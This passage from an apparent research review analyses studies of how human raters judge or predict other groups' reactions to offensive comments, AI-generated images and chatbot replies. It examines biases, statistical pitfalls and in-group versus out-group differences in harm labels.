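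Stereotypes may also affect labels when raters aren't asked about anyone's feelings. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) had 857 American adults rate the typical member of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and women, for traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then decide which of 56 social media posts about these groups were hate speech. Participants labelled about 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave it for intelligence on an eight-point scale, which compounds to about 23% more over the whole scale (1.03⁷). Their ratings of a group's warmth made no clear difference.

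Political views, for example, could affect both raters' opinions of a group and their judgments of hate speech against it, so the association doesn't show that low opinions cause raters to miss hate speech. Participants were judging whether a post attacked a group's dignity, so the association also doesn't show whether they predicted too little hurt.

### Predictions checked against the group's own answers

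The evidence is different when researchers also ask the group's members how they feel. In the research poster *How Angry Are You About Societal Inequity?*, Mittal, Fa-Kaji and colleagues asked Black and white Americans how they felt about white privilege and how they thought the other group's members in the same survey felt on average. This let them compare each prediction with the answers of the people it was about.

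In Mittal and colleagues' study, white participants overestimated how negatively Black participants felt (a coefficient of 0.58 in the statistical model), and Black participants underestimated how negatively white participants felt (0.47). The poster's subtitle states the reverse, that people underestimate minority groups' anger and overestimate majority groups' anger. The subtitle could still be right about anger alone, because the figures are for negative emotion overall and the study measured ten emotions, including guilt, fear and confusion. However, the study's hypotheses and conclusions match the figures.

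One proposed explanation is that people misjudge the other group's feelings because they misjudge its motives. In a second study, 230 Black participants overestimated how much white participants wanted to preserve social hierarchies, while 295 white participants underestimated how much Black participants did. Someone who seems to want a hierarchy to continue would presumably be less upset by it. If so, a rater could mispredict a group's emotions without holding any stereotype about those emotions.

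Another study, with 394 participants, compared predictions with behaviour. White participants expected 65% of Black participants to sign a petition for racial equity, but 22% did. Black participants expected 34% of white participants to sign, but 12% did. Black participants therefore overestimated white people's willingness to act in this study, though they underestimated white people's negative feelings in another. A rater may likewise make one error when predicting how a group would feel about a reply and a different error when predicting whether the group would complain.

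Feelings about white privilege are also quite different from the hurt caused by an insult, since a white participant's negative feelings might be guilt or irritation at the question. Mittal and colleagues' results are evidence against assuming that outsiders always underestimate a minority's reaction, but they don't show how large the error would be for a chatbot reply.

*The Emotional Impact of Ambivalent Sexism* (Bosson, Pinel and Vandello, 2009) covers remarks much closer to those raters judge, both hostile sexism, such as calling a woman an "aggressive bitch", and benevolent sexism, such as calling her a "sweet girl". In the study, 75 female students recalled a sexist incident and reported how they had felt and how long they took to recover. Another 113 students, both men and women, predicted how a woman would react to one of the two kinds of sexism. The predictors overestimated the distress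 caused by hostile sexism and underestimated the distress caused by benevolent sexism. They made the same errors about recovery time, and their errors about initial distress fully accounted for those about recovery.

A rater might make the second mistake with the line about the Korean American accountant, which also sounds kind. But the women in the study chose which incidents to recall, and they may have forgotten most mildly patronising remarks and remembered one that hurt unusually badly. If so, students who correctly predicted the effect of a typical remark would seem to have underestimated how much such remarks hurt.

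Simply naming a person's group can also make predictions more extreme. The Association for Psychological Science's *Stereotypes Skew Our Predictions of Others' Pains and Pleasures* describes experiments in which the psychologist Cikara and her collaborators compared predictions with people's own reports. Participants predicted fairly accurately how "a person" would feel about their party winning or losing the midterm elections. When participants knew which party the person belonged to, their predictions were more extreme and less accurate. Before a Harvard–Yale football game, students overestimated how unhappy a losing fan would be only when they knew the fan supported Yale.

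Supporters' disappointment at losing differs from hurt at an insult, but asking raters how "Asian Americans" would react, rather than "the person described", might encourage them to picture members who care more than most. A developer who wants to predict the group mean has to name the group somehow, but could compare the predictions from both wordings with the group's own ratings.

### Errors that cancel across groups

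Beliefs about hardship could have led the raters in the heating example to the third row of the table. Suppose one rater correctly judges that the reply would cause him a harm of 2. He thinks poor people are tougher than he is, so he subtracts 0.4 and predicts 1.6 for them, but the actual harm would be 2.4. He thinks wealthy people are more delicate, so he adds 0.5 and predicts 2.5 for them, but the actual harm would be 1.8.

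| | His own reaction | Adjustment he makes | Prediction | Group mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor users | 2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Wealthy users | 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | +0.7 |

His two errors nearly cancel, averaging (−0.8 + 0.7) / 2, or −0.05. But if a score of 2 or more counts as unsafe, he labels the reply safe for the users it hurts more and unsafe for those it hurts less, and both labels are wrong. Adding 0.05 to all his scores would remove the average bias but leave him wrong by 0.75 for each group.

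His average error also depends on which replies he rates. It is −0.65 if 90 of 100 such replies are to poor users, and +0.55 if 90 are to wealthy users. One developer could test him and find him too insensitive while another finds him too sensitive, even though his beliefs haven't changed.

Pooling different raters can hide errors in the same way. Mittal and colleagues' coefficients were +0.58 for white participants' predictions and −0.47 for Black participants'. The average of the two is about +0.06, which would make people seem to judge the other group's feelings almost perfectly.

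Researchers can avoid this by reporting the bias separately for each affected group and for each group of raters, whether people or language models make the predictions. Bosson and colleagues' results suggest also separating hostile remarks from patronising ones, since errors about the two could cancel out within a single group.

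## Studies in which raters predicted other people's reactions

Most of the predictions described so far came from volunteers in psychology experiments. Three larger datasets contain paid raters' predictions of how other people would react to online comments or AI-generated images. The affected groups also rated the comments themselves, so we can measure how far off the predictions were. For the images, the size of the error depends on whom raters had in mind when they predicted how "others" would react.

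### Predicting what offends another political group

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) presents VOICED, a dataset of 2,310 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Weerasooriya and colleagues hired 753 Americans (267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six from each group. They set this quota because two thirds of the people in their pilot study were Democrats and only 11% were Independents.

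Each rater said how offensive they found a comment and predicted how offensive members of each of the other two political groups would find it. One comment, for example, said that Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection should be in prison. Most Republican raters found it offensive and thought Independents would too, but most Independents didn't.

Weerasooriya and colleagues reduced each group's answers to a single label per comment, "offensive" or "not offensive", by majority vote. They then used kappa to measure how well the predictions agreed with the affected group's own labels. Kappa doesn't show whether the predictors overestimated or underestimated offense, but we can calculate that from their appendix, which gives the share of each kind of disagreement. In the table, "missed" is the share of comments that offended the group but that the predictors thought wouldn't, and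 "amplified" is the reverse. The figures are for the 1,110 comments on politics in general.

| Predictors | Group they predicted | Kappa | Agreement | Missed | Amplified | Net error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 80.0% | 10.5% | 9.5% | −1.0 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 82.1% | 5.8% | 12.1% | +6.2 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 82.8% | 7.1% | 10.1% | +3.0 |
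| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 86.2% | 3.6% | 10.2% | +6.6 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 83.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% | −0.3 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 85.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% | −0.1 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and also the hardest group to predict. The kappas support this, but the differences are small. Republicans predicted Democrats less well than Independents did (0.38 against 0.46), and predicted Independents less well than Democrats did (0.37 against 0.43). Neither Democrats nor Independents scored above 0.37 when predicting Republicans.

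The predictions rank differently by net error than by kappa. Independents' predictions about Democrats had the highest kappa but also the largest net error. Independents overpredicted offence by more than 6 percentage points for both parties, while Republicans were almost exactly right on average about Independents. On 1,110 comments, McNemar's test gives about 35 for Independents predicting Democrats, 24 for Independents predicting Republicans and 5.8 for Republicans predicting Democrats, all above the usual threshold of 3.84. The 5.8 is weak evidence because the same people rated 30 comments at a time.

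Independents also misjudged how the parties differed from them. They found 84.7% of the comments offensive, and expected Democrats to find 88.4% offensive and Republicans 86.9%. The true figures were 81.8% and 80.7%. In the two-step model, Independents adjusted upward from their own reactions, when they should have adjusted slightly downward. If they had assumed that everyone would react as they did, they would have overpredicted by only 3 or 4 points.

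Trying to predict another group's labels hardly improved raters' agreement with that group. Democrats' and Republicans' own labels agreed with a kappa of 0.34, and their predictions of each other's labels reached only 0.37 and 0.38. Independents' own labels matched Republicans' labels better (0.39) than Independents' predictions did (0.35). Republicans' own labels also matched Independents' labels slightly better than Republicans' predictions did. A person who called every comment offensive would have agreed with Republicans on 80.7% of the comments, slightly more often than Democrats' predictions did.

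### Predictors who agree with each other and are still wrong

On the general comments, Democrats' and Independents' predictions of what would offend Republicans agreed more closely (a kappa of 0.49) than any other two sets of labels. But both sets of predictions matched Republicans' own labels much less well. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a moderation team of Democrats and Independents would seem consistent about what offends Republicans, and a manager who checked only for consistency wouldn't notice the mistakes.

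The same pattern was stronger for 600 comments containing the word "abortion". Republicans and Independents agreed strongly about which comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' own labels no better than chance, with a kappa of −0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for Independents.

A further 600 comments contained the word "gun". On these, every kappa between two sets of human labels was between −0.05 and 0.10. The kappa between the labels that Democrats and Independents gave for themselves was −0.04, down from 0.43 on the general comments. Weerasooriya and colleagues interpret this as considerable disagreement, but kappa can also be low when two groups give nearly every comment the same label. We can't tell from the kappas alone whether the groups disagreed about the gun comments or found nearly all of them offensive.

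### How much of the error is noise

Some disagreement would remain even if the predictors were perfect. Suppose a comment offends 60% of Republicans. A well-informed Independent would say that Republicans find it offensive. But if seven randomly chosen Republicans vote, there is only a 71% chance that at least four will find it offensive. On the other 29% of such comments, the Independent would wrongly appear to have exaggerated the offence.

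The opposite happens with comments that offend slightly less than half of the group. But since each group found most of the comments offensive, close votes probably fell above one half more often than below it, which would make even perfect predictors seem to overpredict. This can't explain all of the Independents' error, though, because Democrats' net error against the same Republican labels was −1.0, compared with +6.2 for Independents.

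The label "offensive" also covered a lot of mild content. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters whether each comment should be allowed on social media, and the groups wanted to remove only 17% to 23% of the general comments they had labelled offensive. A rater who predicted that a comment would offend Republicans was therefore usually not predicting that it would hurt them badly.

Haste may have added more noise. The median rater spent 23 minutes on 30 comments, which left 46 seconds to read each one, rate it, make two predictions and decide whether it should be allowed. The same people also gave both the direct ratings and the predictions, which may have made the two more similar.

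### A second analysis of the same ratings

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalyzed VOICED and reached a different conclusion about which party predicts worst. They measured how well individual predictors agreed with individual members of the group, rather than comparing majority votes, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

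They also repeated the analysis after removing 25 people whom a program called CrowdTruth had scored as low-quality raters.

| Predictors | Group they predicted | All raters | Without the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.127 | 0.166 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.163 | 0.191 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.140 | 0.176 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.183 | 0.231 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.171 | 0.200 |
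| Democrats | Independents | 0.145 | 0.200 |

With all raters included, Democrats predicted Republicans' reactions less accurately than Independents did, and predicted Independents' reactions less accurately than Republicans did. Pandita and colleagues describe Democrats as the most isolated group.

The choice of comments probably explains some of the contradiction. Pandita and colleagues included the comments about abortion and guns, while the earlier conclusion about Republicans came from the general comments. On abortion, Republicans predicted Independents' reactions better than Democrats did (kappas of 0.18 and −0.04), the reverse of the result on the general comments. Which party predicts worst therefore seems to depend on the subject.

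The ranking of the parties also depends on a few raters. Without 25 of the several hundred, Democrats and Republicans predicted Independents equally well, so the ranking isn't a sound basis for calling one party more perceptive than another. The 25 weren't necessarily careless, since CrowdTruth gives low scores to people who disagree with others, and removing them was bound to raise agreement.

Pandita and colleagues' figures also suggest a simpler reason why Republicans were hard to predict, which is that they agreed least among themselves. Agreement between individual raters' own judgments was 0.139 for Republicans, 0.176 for Democrats and 0.208 for Independents. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well the average of k raters would agree with the average of another k raters from the same group:

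kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

where α is the agreement between individuals. With six raters, the result is about 0.49 for Republicans, 0.56 for Democrats and 0.61 for Independents. In other words, six Republicans would be only moderately good at predicting the average rating of six other Republicans. The calculation is rough, because α comes from all the comments and the formula applies to averages, not majority votes. Still, it means that outsiders' low scores for Republicans don't have to reflect a poor understanding of Republicans.

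Pandita and colleagues suggest that projects that can't afford to hire enough members of each party could use Independents instead, because Independents' predictions agreed best with what party members said. This calls for caution because, on net, Independents overpredicted both parties' offence at the general comments, and hiring more Independents wouldn't change that.

### Predicting what women and men find toxic

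The study by Duan and colleagues, described earlier, avoided several of these problems. The researchers asked for percentages, kept the predictors separate from the direct raters, and had at least 50 direct ratings per group for each comment instead of six or seven.

Amin and colleagues reanalysed these predictions together with new ones about non-binary people, and found that predictors generally underestimated the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. Duan and colleagues found errors in both directions, which is compatible with this result if the errors on the toxic comments were larger or more common.

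The mix of comments could produce this overall underprediction. On average, 63% of non-binary raters called a comment toxic. Suppose an unsure predictor moves every estimate 30% of the way from the true figure towards 50%. Her predictions will average 59.1%, which is 3.9 points too low. If the researchers had chosen milder comments with an average of 37%, her predictions would have been 3.9 points too high, although she knew just as much about the group. The underprediction may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of comments as much as how people see women, men or non-binary people.

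The answer options may have added a little to this pull towards the middle. Predictors chose from bands such as "1–10%" and "91–100%". If researchers score each band at its midpoint, a predictor who correctly chose the top band for a comment that 98% of women found toxic would be scored as predicting 95.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. One who correctly chose "1–10%" for a comment that 2% of women found toxic would be scored as predicting 5.5%, which is 3.5 points too high.

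Predictors made larger errors about the other gender than about their own, and the increase was larger when women predicted men's judgments than when men predicted women's. Amin and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes that shift the prediction in the same direction. A man predicting women's reactions may think mainly of women who are hard to offend, and may also apply his own, higher threshold for calling something toxic. If these mistakes lower his prediction by 6 and 5 points, he is 11 points too low. His squared error is then 0.0121, about twice the sum of the two mistakes' separate squares (0.0061).

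This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why women predicted men's reactions less accurately than men predicted women's. Women may think that men shrug off insults, in line with the beliefs about toughness in the previous section. They may also know less about how men react to comments aimed at men. We can't distinguish mistakes about who is in the group from mistakes about how those people react, because predictors gave only one percentage.

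Amin and colleagues also tested whether predictors knew which comments men and women would judge differently. For each comment, they compared the actual gender gap (the share of women who found it toxic minus the share of men who did) with the same gap in the predictions.

| Who made the predictions | Correlation with the real difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women about women, men about men | 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
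| Men about women, women about men | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

People predicting the other gender's reactions did at least as well on this test, even though their estimates for each gender were less accurate. This suggests they were not only reporting their own reactions. If men had given their own reactions as predictions for women, and women theirs for men, the predicted differences would have been reversed and the correlation negative. Predictors evidently knew something about what each gender minds, perhaps only that people object more to insults aimed at their own gender.

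Neither correlation is high, but even a perfect predictor wouldn't have reached 1, because part of the measured difference between groups is unpredictable sampling error. If 60% of both women and men find a comment toxic, samples of about 55 people from each group will typically differ by around 9 percentage points by chance. This error is larger in comparisons with non-binary people, because their sample is smaller. Predictors had some success in telling which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently (a correlation of 0.31), but almost none with non-binary people and women (0.08). Amin and colleagues attribute the second result to the two groups largely agreeing, which would leave little to predict.

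Amin and colleagues found that the error fell quickly as they averaged predictions from more raters, then levelled off within ten raters, in line with the error formula.

### Predicting how harmful "others" would find an image

DIVE is the only one of the three datasets in which people judged AI outputs. Each rater saw about 50 of the images and scored each one from 0 to 4 for harm to themselves and for predicted harm to others. Rastogi and colleagues publish the average scores for five ethnic groups of roughly equal size. Averaged across the groups, the scores are 0.96 for self and 1.28 for others, so raters expected other people to find the images about a third more harmful than they themselves did.

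We first assume that raters were thinking of people like the rest of the pool. The table, calculated from the published averages, compares each ethnic group's prediction with the average direct rating of the other four groups.

| Raters | Harm to self | Predicted harm to others | Average direct rating of the other four groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.91 | +0.44 |
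| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.95 | +0.41 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.98 | +0.34 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.98 | +0.26 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.01 | +0.14 |

On this reading, every group overpredicted. White raters came closest to the truth, but this may be because they gave the lowest scores for themselves. If raters start from their own reaction and add something for other people, White raters would make the lowest predictions even if they understood other people no better than other groups did.

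If White raters were thinking of Black viewers, their prediction of 1.15 was slightly too low, since Black raters' own average was 1.20. Whether White raters overpredicted or underpredicted therefore depends on which audience they had in mind.

Raters may also have thought of a different group for each image, as their written comments suggested, perhaps the group they expected it to upset most. To test this, a researcher would need to know how the most upset group reacted to each image, which overall averages don't show. Suppose one image upsets only Black viewers and another upsets only South Asian viewers, and each group gives a 2 to the image that upsets it and a 0 to the other. Both groups average 1 over the two images. A rater who correctly predicts the most upset group's reaction will answer 2 both times. If the researcher compares her answers with either group's average, she will seem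 to overpredict by one point.

Raters may also have been thinking of the general public and been right. Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content, and raters could skip any image they didn't want to judge. If the most easily upset people stayed away, the public's average would be higher than the pool's 0.96, and a prediction of 1.28 could be accurate for people outside the pool.

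### Smaller differences between groups of raters

Ratings differed less between groups when raters predicted other people's reactions than when they reported their own. On average, Black raters rated harm to themselves 0.43 points higher than White raters did, but their predictions of harm to others were only 0.20 points higher. The difference between women and men shrank from 0.23 to 0.09 points.

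Rastogi and colleagues found the same narrowing when they compared individual scores and adjusted for the raters' other characteristics and the topic of the image. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57 for harm to self and 0.53 for harm to others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55 for harm to self and 0.52 for harm to others. Differences between age groups were tiny on both questions.

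When raters predicted other people's reactions, 47% of the gap between Black and White raters remained (0.20/0.43), as did about 39% of the gap between women and men. We would expect the gaps to narrow if raters were all trying to estimate the same thing, and to disappear if they had all pictured the same people and known how those people would react. Raters may have projected some of their own reaction onto others. Or they may have pictured different people, with Black raters thinking more often of Black viewers, for instance. In that case, each group could have been right about the people it had in mind.

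The smaller differences when raters were asked about "others" don't necessarily mean that it matters less whom a developer hires to answer that question. The raters could all have shared the same wrong idea of how others react, as the predictors in VOICED sometimes did. Rastogi and colleagues' comparison of agreement within and between groups also can't show whether raters were more consistent about others than about themselves, because it used the larger of each rater's two scores.

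### Why the direction of error differs

Raters underpredicted in the toxicity study and, on the most literal reading of "others", overpredicted in DIVE. They could have done both by staying too close to the middle of the scale. DIVE raters' own scores averaged 0.96, and the predicted 1.28 is about 31% of the way from there to the midpoint of 2. The same proportional shift from an average of 63% would make raters in the toxicity study underpredict by about 4 points.

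A pull towards the middle does not explain the VOICED results, however. The three groups found between 81% and 85% of the general comments offensive, so such a pull should have made predictors underestimate offence. Democrats' and Republicans' predictions were within 3 points of the actual figures, and Independents overestimated offence. Independents may really have believed that people who join a party are quick to take offence.

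Researchers could test the explanation on DIVE's existing ratings by using half of the raters to sort the images and the other half to measure the errors, as described earlier. If raters stay near the middle of the scale, their predictions should be too high for the mild images and too low for those with an average direct rating above 2. If they believe that other people are more easily upset than they are, their predictions should also exceed the direct ratings for the harmful images, at least until the scores approach 4, the top of the scale.

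## Studies comparing raters inside and outside the targeted group

Studies comparing harm ratings from raters inside and outside the targeted group have conflicting results. In some, in-group raters see more harm, in others out-group raters do, and in a few the direction depends on which group is targeted. The studies also asked different questions, and most asked raters for their own view, so the out-group raters weren't predicting anyone's reaction.

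### Predicting what is toxic to a group

ModelCitizens (2025) is an exception, because Suvarna and colleagues asked raters how "toxic, offensive or harmful" a comment was to the targeted group, such as the LGBTQ+ community. They recruited 828 people in the United States for panels of three in-group and three out-group raters. But they told raters to answer "based on your opinion", so some may have given their own view of the comment instead of predicting its harm to the group.

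Suvarna and colleagues took 2,520 posts from Toxigen, a collection of statements that a language model wrote about minority groups, and balanced posts with high and low toxicity scores. They then had GPT-4o write conversations around the posts, which added 4,302 items for a total of 6,822.

The two sides' labels differed on 27.5% of the items. Amplified harm was more common overall than missed harm, which chance alone wouldn't explain, and the balance depended on the group:

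- Out-group raters gave higher scores than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Amplified harm was the more common kind of disagreement for these groups and for Jewish people.
- Out-group raters gave lower scores to posts about Asians, and missed harm was more common.
- Missed and amplified harm were roughly balanced for Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

Guessing near the middle of the scale can't easily explain the amplified harm, though it could explain several earlier results. Only scores above 3 out of 5 counted as toxic, so a rater who always guessed 3 would be counted as calling every post harmless.

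Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive to attacks on some groups and so overestimate the harm to those groups. This may be right, but they didn't measure it, and it wouldn't by itself explain the result for Asians. One possible explanation for that result is that stereotypes about Asians often sound kind, like the chatbot's line about the Korean American accountant or a post in the dataset that says all Asians love kung fu movies.

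### Adding a conversation

GPT-4o wrote a hostile conversation and a harmless one for each post. For example, the claim that immigrants take people's jobs could appear in a conversation among people who agree with it or in one about why it is a myth. Suvarna and colleagues kept the 85% of conversations that in-group raters found realistic.

Adding conversations reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because missed harm became more common. Amplified harm was still more common than missed harm overall. The conversations also changed labels, mainly from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and mainly from toxic to harmless for the other groups.

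Missed harm may have risen because in-group raters noticed hostility in the conversations that others overlooked, or because friendly conversations reassured out-group raters too easily. Separate results for the hostile and harmless conversations would distinguish these explanations, but Suvarna and colleagues combined the results. Raters also saw the posts alone first and with conversations later, so some may have changed their scores because they assumed the added conversations were supposed to matter.

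### Judging whether a chatbot broke a rule

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used dialogues in which participants tried to make a chatbot break rules, a practice called red teaming. In the relevant dialogues, they tried to get it to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Asian women. Other participants then judged whether the chatbot had definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not broken the rule. The table shows how often they answered "definitely" or "probably".

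| Rule | In-group raters | Out-group raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper's main text gives 30% as the out-group rate for both rules together, but its results table gives 39% and its appendix 38%. The separate out-group rates are both 41%, and a combined rate can't be lower than both, so 30% can't be right if the separate rates are correct. Even 39% is slightly too low, so the combined figure may cover a slightly different set of dialogues. The gap between in-group and out-group raters is probably around 6 percentage points, not 15.

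Some of that gap may exist because in-group and out-group raters mostly rated different dialogues. Only 17% of the dialogues had raters from both groups, while 59% had only in-group raters and 24% had only out-group raters. Comparing the two groups' ratings on that 17% would be a fairer test.

The instructions may also have contributed. Participants read that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it, and that they themselves were best suited to evaluate dialogues from the perspective of their own groups. Reading this may have made them look harder for violations.

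The raters' written reasons suggest that in-group and out-group raters applied different standards. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they were more willing to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer. Raters also disagreed about what the rules meant, for example whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them. An out-group rater could therefore think a reply would hurt the group and still answer that it broke no rule.

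### Raters giving their own view

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues published ratings of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments concerned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five "control" raters, who belonged to neither group, judged every comment. The table compares the African American and LGBTQ raters' odds of giving a more severe label with those of the control raters. A value above 1 means the group was more severe than the control raters.

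| Label | LGBTQ raters | African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If 20% of control raters called a comment toxic, odds 1.04 times as high would mean that about 21% of LGBTQ raters did. But the analysis covered all the comments, including those about the other group or neither, so the differences could be larger on comments about the raters' own group. Recruitment may also have made the pools more alike, because candidates answered 50 test questions, saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and were more likely to be selected if they scored well.

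The averages also hide disagreements in opposite directions. On about 12% of comments, an identity pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale. The control raters judged more of these comments toxic. Where they differed this much from African American raters, they judged 7.2% of the comments toxic, while the African American raters judged 4.5% toxic. For the comparison with LGBTQ raters, the figures were 6.6% and 5.3%.

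Four of five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, called this comment toxic: "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. All five African American raters, but no control raters, objected to a pointed remark that a news story hadn't mentioned the races of a black killer and his white victims. Out-group raters may sometimes react to the mention of a group and overlook an insinuation about it. These comments come from the 100 largest disagreements, though, so they can't show how often this happens.

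Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, presented POPQUORN, a dataset that includes offensiveness ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments. Their 262 raters matched the US population by sex, age and race. Raters answered "how offensive do you think it is?" on a scale from 1 to 5, with no target group named on the form. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters, after adjustment for age, gender and education.

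This difference could come from a general preference for higher numbers on the scale, which would also explain why, in another part of the project, Black raters scored the same emails as more polite than other raters did. The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because the sample probably included only about 35 Black raters and the statistical model adjusted for differences between comments but not between individual raters, each of whom scored 50 comments.

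Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. They reanalysed 135,556 labels from 8,472 raters, who had judged whether posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube were hate speech. For 29 characteristics, such as being Black or being over a certain age, they compared raters who had the characteristic (in-group raters) with everyone else on posts about that group. The two sets of raters differed significantly for 16 characteristics. In-group raters labelled more posts as hate for 10 of these and fewer for 6.

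Giorgi and colleagues measured the direction of disagreement with

I = (H − L) / (H + L)

where H is the number of disagreements in which the chosen raters gave the more severe label, and L the number in which they gave the less severe one. A value of 0 means that the disagreements balance out. Most of the significant values for in-group raters were between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, in-group raters were more severe in 62.5% of disagreements and less severe in 37.5%.

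Some of the largest differences concerned transgender people. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested whether raters' backgrounds explain sharp splits in toxicity labels. Ethnicity and gender consistently explained part of the division, and the split was strongest for transgender raters in the one dataset that identified them. The paper's measure doesn't show which side gave the more severe ratings.

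Giorgi and colleagues say that some groups "overestimate" or "underestimate" hate, but they have no correct answer to compare the labels with. Their results show only that one set of labels was more severe than the other.

### Disabled and non-disabled raters

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rated comments for toxicity on a 10-point scale. Disabled raters averaged 7.07 and non-disabled raters 6.01 on the 175 comments that the researchers had classed as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people).

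The way the researchers chose comments probably favoured this result. They searched Twitter and Reddit for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist or offensive, and added examples from interviews and other research. So at least one disabled person had usually objected to a comment before it entered the study. Choosing comments that non-disabled people had reported might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

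About two thirds of the ableist comments were patronising or intrusive, such as telling someone how brave they are for living with a disability, rather than openly hostile. Non-disabled raters may have missed the harm in these comments, much as the students described in an earlier section underestimated the distress caused by benevolent sexism. Testing this would require separate averages for patronising and hostile comments.

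Survey wording can also make it hard to tell whose view raters gave. The survey in *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) began, "A person with a disability goes on social media and reads the following comment", then asked how toxic the comment was. Non-disabled raters might have answered for themselves or for the person described.

### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

Some groups have reclaimed slurs that others used against them, and members now use these words with affection or pride. A rater outside the group may mistake this use for an attack and overestimate the harm.

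Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three reclaimed slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For each slur, six to nine raters from the targeted group judged 100 posts. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and then if the author didn't. For the slurs against Black and LGBTQ+ people, raters were less willing to have a post reported if its author belonged to the group. The form put the two questions side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference.

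Raters who agree about everything except who wrote a post can therefore give it different scores. Suppose everyone would score a post 1 if a group member wrote it and 4 if an outsider did. In-group raters think there is a 70% chance that the author is a member, so on average they give it

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9

Out-group raters think the chance is only 30%, so they rate it 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. With a cut-off of 3, this counts as amplified harm, even though they correctly judged how the group would feel about either author.

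This explanation fits the three groups whose posts got higher scores from out-group raters in ModelCitizens, but it may not apply to many of those posts, because Toxigen's machine-written statements are meant to include implicit hate speech, which doesn't depend on slurs. Chance and colleagues also had no out-group raters, so they showed that the author's assumed identity matters to group members, but not that it makes their ratings differ from other people's.

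The in-group raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether to report posts by group members was between 0.17 and 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At 0.17, the Spearman–Brown formula used earlier gives an expected correlation of only about 0.55 between the average of six raters and the average of another six. The raters came from networks of Black, queer and female AI researchers, and a broader sample could disagree even more.

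Dialect could have a similar effect if out-group raters mistake African American English for rudeness. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes* with 641 raters and 15 posts. Black and white raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, also found no effect of race on ratings of such posts, but conservative raters scored them as more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Dialect may therefore explain some high toxicity scores, but these results are evidence against it creating a large gap between Black and white raters in general.

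### Possible reasons for the conflict

| Study | What raters judged | Material | Who gave higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suvarna and colleagues | Toxicity to the targeted group | Machine-written posts | Out-group for Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women; in-group for Asians |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Whether a chatbot broke a rule | Dialogues meant to provoke it | In-group, for hate speech |
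| Goyal and colleagues | Toxicity in general | News comments | Usually in-group, by a little |
| Pei and Jurgens | Their own view of offensiveness | Reddit comments | Black raters, with no target group named |
| Giorgi and colleagues | Whether a post was hate speech | Social media posts | In-group in 10 cases, out-group in 6 |
| Phutane and colleagues | Toxicity in general | Mostly comments that disabled people had objected to | In-group |
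| Sap and colleagues | Their own view of offensiveness | Posts prejudiced against Black people | Black raters, slightly |

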